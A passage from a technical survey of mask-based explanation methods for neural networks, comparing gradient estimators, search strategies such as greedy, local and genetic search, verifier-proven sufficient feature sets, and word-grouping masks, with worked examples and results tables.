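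For example, if the noisy scores in the four-feature model are 1.2 for A, −0.4 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.5 for D, and k is 2, the first mask is {A,D}. With only A and D present, formula F has a slope of 0.8 for both B and C and zero for A and D. Adding these slopes to the scores gives 1.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.5, so the second mask is {A,C}. The update raises C, lowers D and leaves A and B unchanged.

I-MLE needs only a way to find the highest-scoring mask, so it also works under constraints more complicated than a fixed size. Its gradient estimates are biased because, like the straight-through method, it uses the slope at a binary mask to approximate the effect of switching a feature on or off. Adding noise to each feature separately also only approximates the intended distribution over subsets, though Niepert and colleagues designed a noise distribution that comes closer.

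*SIMPLE* (Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) removes the second source of error. It draws exact samples using the feature-by-feature calculation described above. The same calculation gives each feature's marginal, the probability that a random set of exactly k features includes it, which is used in the backward pass. The gradient estimate combines the model's slope at the sampled mask with the exact rate at which the marginals change.

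Ahmed and colleagues measured the bias and variance of gradient estimators on a problem with five of ten features kept, where all 252 subsets can be enumerated. The score-function estimator had no bias but high variance, relaxed subset sampling had both, and I-MLE had very high bias and very low variance. SIMPLE had less bias and less variance than the other biased methods, but the problem suited it because the objective was quadratic and the average marginal was exactly one half. If every marginal equals one half, the slopes at binary masks average to the correct value, so that source of bias disappears.

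Both groups also tested selectors that pick words from beer reviews, together with a network that predicts the rating from those words. The table shows the results for aroma ratings with ten words selected. Precision is the share of selected words that human annotators marked as relevant.

| Method | Prediction error (×100) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 6.68 | 26.7 |
| Straight-through | 4.44 | 38.9 |
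| Xie and Ermon | 2.67 | 44.4 |
| I-MLE | 2.71 | 48.0 |
| SIMPLE | 2.23 | 47.2 |

L2X did far worse here than in Xie and Ermon's comparison, and its precision varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9.4 points). With 15 words, SIMPLE's error rose to 3.20, above the 2.52 of relaxed subset sampling, but its precision was higher, at 53 per cent against 38. Randomness was essential to I-MLE. When Niepert and colleagues removed the noise and always used the highest-scoring words, precision fell to 14.6 per cent, perhaps because words outside the first selection were rarely tried.

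### How the estimators compare

| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Needs model gradients | Model receives binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | None | High | No | Yes |
| Score function with a good baseline | None | Lower, but grows with the number of features | No | Yes |
| REBAR | None | Low | Yes | Yes, plus relaxed masks for the control variate |
| Gumbel-softmax | Falls with temperature | Rises as temperature falls | Yes | No |
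| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Remains at any temperature | Rises as temperature falls | Yes | Yes |
| Hard concrete | Some, from entries between 0 and 1 | Depends on temperature | Yes | Partly |
| L2X | Some, from relaxation and duplicate draws | Depends on temperature | Yes | No |
| Relaxed subset sampling | Falls with temperature | Rises as temperature falls | Yes | No |
| Score function for k features, with control variate | None | Moderate | No | Yes |
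| I-MLE | High | Very low | Yes | Yes |
| SIMPLE | Lower than I-MLE | Low | Yes | Yes |

Recent work has focused on reducing the bias of methods that run the model on discrete samples. In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) prove that for common discrete variables, no way of weighting the model's slopes gives the correct gradient for every smooth response. They therefore require the gradient to be exact only for polynomials up to a chosen degree. Of the weightings that meet this requirement, they choose the one whose weights vary least.

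For a single mask entry, the correct gradient is f(1) − f(0). The basic straight-through estimator averages the slopes at the two ends, f′(1) and f′(0), in proportion to how often it draws them. This is exact only for a straight-line response. Dividing the slope by 2p when the feature is kept and by 2(1 − p) when it is hidden makes the average (f′(0) + f′(1))/2, which is also exact for a quadratic response. Reweighting cannot do better than this because a binary entry gives slopes at only two points, and the classifier that recognises C between 40 and 60 per cent visibility still yields a gradient of zero.

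ReinMax, a 2023 method for categorical variables, is also exact for quadratic responses, and He and Wu call its results consistently excellent across benchmarks. A 2026 estimator by Hooper and Shekhovtsov has weights with lower variance in theory but does not consistently beat ReinMax in practice. He and Wu's own estimators matched or outperformed tuned alternatives, but these tests used models with random counts instead of feature masks.

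Another unbiased estimator runs the model once with a feature kept and once with it hidden, then takes the difference. He and Wu discuss this as measure-valued derivatives. In the four-feature model with keep-probabilities of 0.5, it lowers the variance for C from 0.24 to 0.12 and gives exactly zero for D in every draw. It takes one extra run per feature, or five runs per mask. With the same five runs, the score-function estimator with its baseline has almost the same total variance over the four features, 0.39 compared with 0.36 for the difference estimator.

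## Searching for a binary mask directly

A direct search uses binary masks throughout, so the final mask needs no rounding. It tries a mask, runs the model on the masked input, and uses the output to choose the next mask. It needs no gradients, so it works on models that return only outputs. Its main limitation is the query budget, the number of model runs allowed for one explanation.

Suppose an analyst divides an image into 64 regions and wants the 8 that best preserve the prediction. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose them, and trying them all at 1,000 model runs per second would take 51 days. Greedy selection takes only 64 + 63 + … + 57 = 484 runs. It tries each region alone, keeps the best, tries adding each of the remaining 63, and continues until it has 8 regions. Ranking all 64 regions this way takes 2,080 runs.

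### Evidence that works only in combination

Greedy selection scores each feature by what it adds to the features already chosen, so it can miss features that help only together. Suppose a mask may keep two of four features, A, B, C and D. The model outputs 0.9 if A and B are both present, 0.3 if D is present without that pair, and 0.1 otherwise. Greedy selection picks D first, because A, B and C each give only 0.1 alone. The output then stays at 0.3 whichever feature it adds next, so it never finds {A,B}. It also takes seven model runs, one more than testing all six pairs.

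A classical result guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest possible gain if adding a feature never lowers the output and a feature's contribution never increases as the mask grows. The example breaks the second condition, since B adds nothing to an empty mask but adds 0.8 once A is present. Greedy selection gains 0.2 here out of a possible 0.8.

Carter and colleagues' method avoids this mistake by starting from the full input and hiding one feature at a time. Hiding A or B lowers the output to 0.3, while hiding C or D changes nothing, so the method hides C and D first and keeps {A,B}. However, narrowing 64 regions down to 8 this way takes 2,044 runs instead of 484. The method can also fail when evidence is redundant. In the first section's model, hiding C first leads to {A,B} instead of {C}.

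### Beams, random draws and bandits

Beam search extends several partial masks at each step instead of one. With a beam of width 3, the first step in the example keeps D and two of the other three features. These two include at least one of A and B, so the second step finds {A,B}. Choosing 8 of 64 regions with this width takes up to 64 + 3 × 420 = 1,324 runs. Beam search can still fail when many features look equally useless at first. If 60 regions tie at 0.1, a beam of width 3 will probably drop both members of the useful pair.

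Random search draws masks of the required size and keeps the best one. Its success depends on the share of masks that are good, not on how many masks exist. If 1 mask in 200 is good, 1,000 draws find a good one with probability 99.3 per cent. If only 1 in a million is good, the probability falls to 0.1 per cent. Redundant evidence helps random search because it makes good masks more common.

Anchors, a 2018 method by Ribeiro and colleagues, tests each candidate against many sampled inputs instead of one masked input. As Hase and colleagues describe it, Anchors looks for a set of features that almost always yields the original prediction on inputs sampled around the original. Each sample requires a model run, so Anchors uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose which candidates to sample further. Suppose three candidates preserve the prediction in 9, 8 and 2 of their first ten samples.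 The third is almost certainly not the best, so the algorithm uses further runs to compare the first two. Anchors combines this with a beam search that builds up the candidates.

### Genetic search over time series

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of masks, combines good ones, and makes random changes. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this to time series. Each mask consists of several strips, each covering one measured quantity over consecutive time steps, such as a patient's heart rate from hour 30 to hour 36. The algorithm searches for the strips that change the prediction most when replaced.

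The masks sit on a two-dimensional grid, and each one can combine only with its neighbours. In every generation, a mask may undergo one of three operations:

- In crossover, it pairs with a neighbour that scores at least as well, and their offspring takes each strip from one parent or the other, favouring the better parent.
- In mutation, a new random strip replaces an old one.
- In translation, a strip moves a few steps earlier or later. This helps when a strip covers the right quantity at slightly the wrong time, because a random replacement would probably lose the quantity as well.

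Lu and colleagues compared CGS-Mask with Dynamask on a test like the simplest one used for Dynamask, with 2,500 entries, 5 per cent of them relevant. CGS-Mask had an average recall of 0.81, against 0.58 for Dynamask, at almost the same precision. The mask's contrast explains part of the gain, as in Dynamask's own comparison, because a binary mask selects the same entries at every cut-off. Recall was still 0.75 with strips only one time step long, so the strips account for a small part of the gain.

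In hospital records, Lu and colleagues replaced the 10 per cent of entries that each method ranked highest. The resulting change in the prediction, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.084 for CGS-Mask and 0.072 for Dynamask. CGS-Mask optimises this quantity, so its higher score was expected. An ordinary genetic algorithm without the grid reached 0.080, and since the results varied by about 0.004, the grid may not have helped.

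Lu and colleagues also asked 254 people to compare masks. Asked which features mattered, people answered in about 6 seconds with the strip mask and were right 85 per cent of the time. With masks of graded scores, they took 19 seconds and were right 41 per cent of the time. The study tested how easily people read the masks, and an incorrect mask can be just as easy to read as a correct one.

### A comparison with equal budgets

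Search methods are hard to compare if some use more passes through the model than others. In 2021, Hase and colleagues gave each method about 1,000 passes per explanation, counting both forward and backward passes. They explained the predictions of BERT models on six text datasets, with 500 texts from each, and averaged the results over several mask sizes.

Their own method, parallel local search, starts from ten random masks of the required size and allows each 100 runs. Each run tests a swap of one kept token for one hidden token and accepts it only if the score improves. The ten searches share a record of the masks they have tried, so none retests a mask that another has already tested.

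In the example where A and B work only together, a single local search can get stuck at {C,D}, where the output is 0.3 and no single swap raises it. If a search tries swaps in random order and takes the first improvement, it ends at {C,D} with probability 5/18. The probability that ten independent searches all end there is about three in a million.

The other search methods in the comparison included:

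- Ordered search spends a quarter of its budget on LIME, which fits a score to each token, and then tries masks in order of their total score.
- Taylor search uses the model's gradient to predict which swap will help most.
- Gradient search optimises keep-probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax estimator.

The table gives results for ordinarily trained models on SNLI, which has short texts, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about longer passages. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness scores are better.

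| Method | Sufficiency, SNLI | Sufficiency, BoolQ | Comprehensiveness, SNLI | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | −1.17 | 87.95 | 72.78 |
| Random search | −1.54 | −0.58 | 87.36 | 55.78 |
| Ordered search | −1.45 | 0.09 | 87.78 | 51.59 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 2.15 | 82.18 | 52.02 |
| Taylor search | 6.91 | 6.01 | 73.20 | 46.32 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 5.12 | 53.15 | 30.04 |
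| Anchors | 11.93 | 11.98 | 55.72 | 29.87 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its lead for comprehensiveness was 17 points on BoolQ but less than one point on SNLI, probably because BoolQ's texts are longer. SNLI texts average about 24 tokens, so a 5 per cent mask selects two. There are only 276 possible pairs, and a thousand random draws test nearly all of them. BoolQ passages average about 120 tokens, so a 5 per cent mask selects six, and there are 3.7 billion ways to choose them.

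On BoolQ, the two methods' sufficiency scores differed by only 0.6 points. Hase and colleagues hid parts of the passage but never the question, so a small part of the passage may have been enough to keep the model's confidence high. Lowering that confidence was harder, so a better search could gain a larger advantage.

Hase and colleagues judged the methods by the same scores that some of the methods optimised, so the results show which method optimises those scores best, not which explanation is most accurate. LIME is at a disadvantage because it doesn't search for the best-scoring mask, and Anchors is at a similar disadvantage because it optimises a different score, the share of sampled inputs that keep the prediction.

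When Hase and colleagues trained the models on masked texts as well, parallel local search still scored 47.80 for comprehensiveness on BoolQ, against 31.62 for random search, so off-distribution inputs do not explain local search's lead.

Gradient search did surprisingly poorly, given that gradients carry information about every token at once. But each step needs a backward pass, which leaves fewer steps within the budget. Hase and colleagues also tuned the method for sufficiency with about 5 per cent of the tokens kept, then tested it on both scores at several sizes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against gradient methods in general, but it shows that a mask optimiser should have to beat random search with the same budget.

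### Starting from a group of regions

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses greedy selection's difficulty with combinations of image regions. It proposes two methods, CoPAIR and TRACE, that find a promising group of regions before any ranking begins. A ranking method can then order the remaining regions, or the analyst can use the group itself as the explanation.

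Gu and colleagues tried two ranking methods, greedy selection and PhaseWin. The number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of regions for PhaseWin and quadratically for greedy selection. PhaseWin does worse than greedy selection mainly on images where the division into regions splits the evidence. For example, if a bird's head falls across three regions, none of them may be enough alone.

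CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into larger groups. It runs the model on each group alone, keeps the best few, and tries every pair of those. Testing eight groups alone and in all 28 pairs would take 36 runs. CoPAIR chooses the best pair unless one group does almost as well alone and reaches a set threshold. If the chosen pair falls below the threshold, CoPAIR adds a third group.

A large group usually contains some irrelevant regions, so CoPAIR greedily ranks the original regions in the group it chooses and keeps only enough of them to reach 80 per cent of the group's output. It returns the rest to the pool. CoPAIR can still miss a useful pair if both members score poorly alone, because it forms pairs only from the groups that scored best individually.

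### TRACE step by step

TRACE searches masks of exactly k regions without merging any. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general search technique that draws random candidates, selects the best, and makes similar candidates more likely in the next round. Each region i has a score θᵢ, which starts at zero. A round has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of masks by adding Gumbel noise to the scores and keeping the k highest, as in Xie and Ermon's method.
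2. Run the model on each masked input.
3. Select the masks with the highest outputs, called the elite.
4. For each region, compute p̂ᵢ, the share of elite masks that contain it, and pull this share towards the average, k/n, where n is the number of regions:

   p̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)·p̂ᵢ + λ·k/n

5. Move each score part of the way towards the log-odds of this share:

   θᵢ ← (1 − η)·θᵢ + η·log(p̃ᵢ/(1 − p̃ᵢ))

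After a fixed number of rounds, TRACE returns the best mask it has tried in any round. Step 4 prevents a region from disappearing permanently just because one small elite happened not to contain it.

In the four-feature example, suppose the elite of the first round consists of {A,B} and {A,D}. The shares are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and D, and 0 for C. With λ = 0.2, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With η = 0.5, the new scores are 1.10 for A, 0 for B and D, and −1.10 for C. With standard Gumbel noise, the probability of drawing {A,B} rises from 17 to 37 per cent. TRACE has already drawn the best mask in this case. With 64 regions, the first round usually contains only parts of a good mask, and the update makes TRACE more likely to draw those parts together.

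TRACE stores one score per region, so it can't record which regions belong together. If half the elite masks are {A,B} and the other half are {C,D}, every region has a share of 0.5 and all the scores stay at zero. The next round is then no better than random search, although TRACE still keeps the best mask found so far.

Gu and colleagues estimate how much the updates improve a search of five rounds with 32 masks each. They count a mask as good if it achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible output. If 0.5 per cent of masks are good, 160 purely random draws find one with probability 55 per cent. If every round multiplies the odds of drawing a good mask by 1.5, the probability rises to 88 per cent. They assume this factor of 1.5 without measuring it. Their theoretical explanation for it also assumes that adding evidence never lowers the main part of the output, whereas real classifiers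 sometimes respond more strongly when part of an object is hidden.

### Results on classifiers and multimodal models

Gu and colleagues divided images into about 64 regions and measured the insertion score, where higher is better. The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs on two networks. CLIP RN101 was trained on images paired with captions, and ResNet-101 on labelled images. The number of runs includes the initial search.

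| Method | Insertion, CLIP RN101 | Runs, CLIP RN101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Runs, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 3,390 | 0.839 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 3,580 | 0.848 | 3,730 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 1,790 | 0.804 | 1,750 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 1,670 | 0.815 | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638 | 1,760 | 0.821 | 1,520 |

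Greedy selection took about twice the 2,080 runs calculated earlier. This would make sense if the objective requires two model runs per candidate, one with only the chosen regions and one with only the others.

The clearest gain was on CLIP RN101, where CoPAIR followed by PhaseWin matched greedy selection with 41 per cent as many runs. On ResNet-101 the differences were smaller, and CoPAIR slightly lowered the insertion score of greedy selection. On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting greedy selection from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868.

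Starting greedy selection from TRACE, however, worsened the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.046 to 0.072 on CLIP RN101 and from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101. TRACE searches only for regions that are enough by themselves to support the prediction, so similar evidence elsewhere in the image may keep the class score high when a deletion test removes those regions.

Gu and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answer questions about images. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in the picture, starting greedy selection from TRACE raised its insertion scores slightly, from 0.931 to 0.935 and from 0.915 to 0.917 respectively.

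In a second test, each method searched for a set of regions that would make the models correctly answer questions they had got wrong. The questions came from RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. A single TRACE mask corrected 255 of 270 answers (94.4 per cent) from Qwen and 288 of 300 (96 per cent) from LLaVA. CoPAIR corrected 84 and 83 per cent. IGOS++, a successor to I-GOS, corrected 73 and 70 per cent, even though it could try masks of every size from its ranking. TRACE needs no backward pass, so on Qwen it used 7.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 35.2 for IGOS++ and 18.4 for a memory-saving version of IGOS++.

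These corrections show that the image contains regions from which the model can give the right answer, but not that the hidden regions caused the original error, because the search was for a mask that produced the right answer and may have found an unusual one. Because random search did so well in Hase and colleagues' tests, it would also be a stronger comparison than IGOS++ if given the same budget.

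TRACE requires the analyst to choose k in advance, and its random draws can lead to somewhat different masks on different runs.

### Sufficiency that a verifier can prove

In every search described so far, a mask is evaluated by the model's output on one input or a sample of inputs. A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's output for every input in a range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier to find masks with a guarantee.

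For an input x, a set of features S is sufficient within a radius ε if the predicted class stays the same for every input that agrees with x on S and lies within distance ε of x. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1, and distance means the largest change to any pixel. A pixel outside S with value 0.5 may then take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, independently of the other pixels.

The choice of radius affects the explanation much as the reference value does for ordinary masks. If the radius is so small that no change within it can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient. A larger radius usually requires more features. A pixel that varies by 0.1 remains largely visible, so the proof covers small changes to features outside the explanation, not their removal.

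Sufficiency within a radius is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set always gives another sufficient set. This is because fixing more features only removes inputs from those that must be checked. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this for verification problems.

Sufficiency under one reference value need not be monotone, because each set is tested on a single input and different sets give different inputs. Suppose three features add 3, −4 and 2 to a score relative to their reference values, and a positive total gives a positive prediction. The full input scores 1. Keeping only the first feature scores 3, so it is sufficient, but adding the second lowers the score to −1 and flips the prediction. If the radius is large enough to include the reference values, the first feature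 alone is not sufficient in the verified sense, because the second feature could keep its original value while the third takes its reference value, which again gives a score of −1.

### Deleting features one at a time

Monotonicity makes a simple algorithm work. The algorithm starts with S containing every feature, then goes through the features one at a time, removing each one only if the verifier finds that S would still be sufficient without it. This takes one query per feature, so an input with 784 pixels takes 784 queries.

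The result is subset-minimal after one pass. Suppose the algorithm keeps feature i because S was not sufficient without it. S only gets smaller afterwards, so by monotonicity the final set cannot be sufficient without i either. Without monotonicity, a feature that was needed early might become removable later.

To answer a query, a verifier can pass ranges of values through the network. In a small example by Bassan and colleagues, two of three features are fixed and the third can take any value from 0 to 1. A neuron that receives these features with weights 2, 2 and 1 has an input between 3 and 5. The predicted class's final score lies between 46 and 55, and the other class's between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed features are sufficient.

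If the ranges overlap, the query remains undecided, because the ranges include combinations of values that no real input produces. Many verifiers then split the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the verifier can treat these two cases separately, with tighter ranges in each. Each split may double the number of cases, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

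### Faster proofs

Bassan and colleagues' 2025 method reduces the computation by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the verifier provides an input that appears to change the class, and the method runs the original network on it. If the class really changes, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

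The method reaches the same explanation as deletion on the full network, but in less time. The average time per image fell by 41 per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST), 36 per cent on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and 56 per cent on traffic signs (GTSRB), from 6.5 hours to 2.8 for the traffic signs.

The explanations are also large. With a limit of 100 seconds, the method returned an average of 204 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, while deletion on the full network returned 409.

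Bassan and colleagues checked whether masks from Anchors and from Carter and colleagues' method were sufficient in the verified sense. At most 25 per cent of the masks were sufficient on any of the three datasets, and none of those from Carter and colleagues' method were sufficient on CIFAR-10. Neither method was designed to meet this standard, but the result shows that masks which preserve the prediction on sampled or reference values often fail for some other values of the hidden features.

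Elsaleh and colleagues save time by reusing partial results. While answering a query, a verifier finds combinations of neuron states that no allowed input can produce. If the next query fixes more features, these combinations remain impossible, and the verifier can skip them. This made verification 1.9 times as fast on a different task, splitting a range of inputs into smaller parts, but helped much less with explanations. Results could be reused for only 70 of 1,000 traffic signs, and for those the average explanation within the time limit shrank from 848.5 features to 844.2.

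Another 2026 method, *FAME*, does not need to test features strictly one after another. It found smaller explanations faster than VERIX+, an earlier verifier-based method, on networks that are medium-sized or large for this field. It also measures how far its explanation could be from a minimal one.

These networks are still far smaller than those in everyday use. In another test, Elsaleh and colleagues used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and tried to find the largest radius within which the prediction could not change. Even with reuse, the verifier finished within the time limit for only 185 of 1,000 images, compared with 160 without reuse.

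### Finding the smallest set

One-pass deletion gives a subset-minimal explanation, but not necessarily one with the fewest features. For a general network, finding the smallest explanation takes an exponential number of queries in the worst case. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) shows that far fewer queries are enough for neural additive models, which apply a separate small network to each feature and add up the outputs.

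Suppose the total is 5.2 above the level at which the prediction would change, and changes within the radius could lower the contributions of four features by up to 4, 3, 1 and 0.5. Fixing only the first feature is sufficient, because freeing the other three could lower the total by at most 4.5. If deletion starts with the first feature, however, it frees the first and third, which could lower the total by up to 5, and has to keep the second and fourth, so the explanation has two features instead of one.

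The method therefore computes how far each contribution can fall and sorts the features by this amount. It then uses binary search to find how many can be freed, starting from the smallest possible drop. For 64 features this takes about six queries to the full model instead of 64. Sorting ensures that if the next feature cannot be freed, none of the remaining ones can. (The paper also warns that an unsorted list might switch between sufficient and insufficient several times, but monotonicity rules this out.)

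On a breast cancer dataset, this gave explanations with an average of 4.0 features in 36 seconds, while ordinary deletion gave more than 16 features in about 635 seconds. On the FICO HELOC credit-scoring dataset, explanations had 5.6 features, compared with 9.5 for the better of two deletion orders, but the average time rose from 250 to 318 seconds.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature. This took about five to seven seconds, but only 31 per cent of the resulting explanations on one dataset and 25 per cent on another were sufficient. The samples had missed narrow dips in the small networks' outputs.

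### How hard the exact problem is

The general problem remains hard even if a few exceptions are allowed. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues study sets of features that preserve a prediction with at least a given probability when the other features take random values. They prove that deciding whether such a set of limited size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much harder. The problem is difficult partly because there are exponentially many candidate sets, and partly because checking each one exactly means counting how many combinations of values for the other features preserve the prediction.

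Macdonald and colleagues proved a limit on approximate answers for distortion that also holds here, even when every candidate set either clearly meets or clearly misses the required probability. The difficulty therefore doesn't come only from borderline cases.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that finding a smallest sufficient set is coNP-hard even for a neural additive model with continuous inputs, so no algorithm is likely to be efficient in the worst case. The fast method above avoids most of the queries, but each remaining query can still take exponential time, because finding the lowest output of even one small network is hard. If every feature can take only a fixed number of values, an algorithm can try each value in the corresponding small network and find a smallest sufficient set in polynomial time.

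## Masks that group features

Every search method described so far becomes harder to use as the number of features grows. An analyst can reduce the number of possible masks by grouping features and keeping or hiding each group as a unit. A 224 × 224 image has 2^50,176 possible binary masks over individual pixels, but only 2^64 if the pixels are grouped into 64 regions.

Features may also matter only together. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that removing one pixel is unlikely to change a prediction much. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies networks that predict by adding up one contribution per feature, and proves that when features are correlated, these contributions must misstate the effect of adding features. In its calculations, the minimum error grew exponentially with the number of features. Binary masks don't have to add up in this way, but the result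 shows why a list of single-feature scores can be misleading.

The analyst can fix the groups in advance, as CoPAIR does with its coarse image regions. Alternatively, the optimiser can learn the groups, the form of the mask can tie neighbouring features together, or the mask can act on patterns that each cover many pixels.

### Learning which words belong together

*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduces Group Mask (GMASK), a method for explaining models that compare two texts. Such a model might decide whether two questions are paraphrases, and it often relies on a word in one text together with its counterpart in the other. The number of comparisons needed to test all pairs of n words grows with n². GMASK instead sorts the words into t groups, so the number of values it learns grows with n × t.

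It makes two kinds of random choice. Each word j joins group g with probability φⱼ(g), and GMASK selects one group g with probability ψ(g), the importance of that group. The mask keeps the words in the selected group and replaces the rest with zero vectors. The optimiser adjusts φ and ψ together to minimise

CE − γ₁·[H(Z₁) + H(Z₂)] + γ₂·H(G)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives its original answer from the kept words alone. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Z₁ and Z₂ are the distributions over groups, averaged across the words of the first and second texts respectively, so the middle term rewards spreading each text's words evenly over the groups. G is the selected group, and the last term favours giving one or a few groups most of the importance. Chen and colleagues set γ₁ to 10 and γ₂ to 1.

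One of their examples pairs "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" with "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?" Suppose only four words matter to the search, "portrayed" and "horned" from the first question and "have" and "horns" from the second. An imaginary model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.9 if it sees both "horned" and "horns", and 0.1 otherwise. Either word alone is then as useless as "have". With two groups, and all the importance on the better one, the objective takes these values:

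| Groups | Cross-entropy | H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) | Objective (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {horned, horns} and {portrayed, have} | 0.11 | 1.39 | −13.8 |
| {horned, have} and {portrayed, horns} | 2.30 | 1.39 | −11.6 |
| All four words together | 0.11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One group for each question | 2.30 | 0 | 2.3 |

Keeping all four words preserves the prediction as well as keeping only the matching pair, so the pair scores better only because of the entropy terms. These terms replace a size penalty because they spread the words over t groups, which leaves about 1/t of the words in the selected group.

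After the optimisation, GMASK scores each word by the probability that the mask keeps it, Σ φⱼ(g)·ψ(g). If "horned" belongs to the first group with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the groups have importance 0.8 and 0.2, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The score doesn't show which words were grouped together. The code that Chen and colleagues released saves the words in order of importance, so a reader can see that "horned" and "horns" both matter, but not that they matter as a pair.

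The entropy terms also have a side effect. When each text's words are spread evenly, the average score in each text is exactly 1/t, whatever the model does, so even a model that used only the second text would appear to use both. Finding important words in both texts is therefore weak evidence that the model compares them.

### Sampling and variance in GMASK

Chen and colleagues say the optimisation is difficult because it involves discrete choices and has large variance. They handle the discrete choices with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. To reduce the variance, they draw 100 to 1,000 masks for each input, depending on the model and dataset, and train for up to 100 passes until the probabilities settle.

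Each word starts with probability 1/t of belonging to each group. This makes the groups interchangeable, so the exact gradient is zero, and the search leaves its starting point only because the masks are sampled randomly. Different random draws can make a different group important, which is harmless because the numbering is arbitrary, but they can also lead to different groupings of the words. The experiments measure the quality of the explanations but do not test whether a second run returns the same groups.

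Before GMASK runs, a simpler method called IMASK learns a separate mask entry for each word and passes the top ten words to GMASK. If k₁ of these come from the first text and k₂ from the second, the number of groups is the smaller of k₁ and k₂. With five words from each text there are five groups, so if the words are spread evenly, each group has about one word from each text.

Chen and colleagues tested two models, BERT and an older decomposable attention model, on one dataset about entailment and contradiction (e-SNLI) and three about paraphrases (Quora, QQP and MRPC). They explained predictions for the whole MRPC test set and for 2,000 test examples from each of the other datasets. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the top one to ten words are removed, so higher is better. The information bottleneck is Schulz and colleagues' method.

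| Model and method | e-SNLI | Quora | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, information bottleneck | 0.282 | 0.199 | 0.144 | 0.114 |
| BERT, IMASK | 0.292 | 0.232 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| BERT, GMASK | 0.319 | 0.309 | 0.181 | 0.200 |
| Attention model, information bottleneck | 0.354 | 0.137 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Attention model, IMASK | 0.324 | 0.140 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| Attention model, GMASK | 0.361 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

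GMASK led on all four datasets with BERT, and beat LIME and L2X throughout. With the attention model its lead was small, and the information bottleneck did better on QQP and MRPC. A second test compares removing the most important words first with removing the least important first, and GMASK scored highest in all eight cases. For BERT on Quora it scored 0.726, against 0.303 for IMASK. When BERT was given only the top four words, it repeated its original answer about 80 per cent of the time on every dataset except MRPC, whose texts are about twice as long.

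Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT tends to rely on correlations between words. The comparison with IMASK supports this only in part, because some of GMASK's gain may come from its longer search. GMASK took about 43 seconds per example on BERT, while IMASK took less than one. Hase and colleagues' comparison of replacements also showed that zero vectors are a poor way to hide words from BERT.

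In the question about vikings, GMASK was the only method to put both "horned" and "horns" among its top four words. IMASK and the information bottleneck selected a question mark, which Chen and colleagues call untrustworthy. However, a network might use a question mark to recognise a paraphrase, even though a person would not.

### Words and pixels that influence their neighbours

GMASK can group words from anywhere in two texts. For a phrase or an object, position is a simpler guide, because its parts usually lie next to each other. The smooth masks of extremal perturbations use this, but every bump in them has the same width. In their method MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß let the optimiser learn the widths. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the mask entry for feature j is

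mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i,j)²/σᵢ))

where d(i,j) is the distance between the two features, in words or pixels. At σ = 2, the starting value for texts, a word's weight acts on the next word at 61 per cent of its strength and on the word after that at 14 per cent. At σ = 8 these figures are 88 and 61 per cent. Raising the weight of "good" therefore also raises the mask entry of a "not" in front of it.

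The objective rewards large widths by subtracting a multiple of the average of log σᵢ. Increasing a width from 1 to 2 lowers the objective as much as increasing it from 10 to 20, so widening an already large width gains little. The optimiser can also keep a width small where a sharp boundary improves the rest of the objective, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's coarse grid rules out sharp boundaries everywhere.

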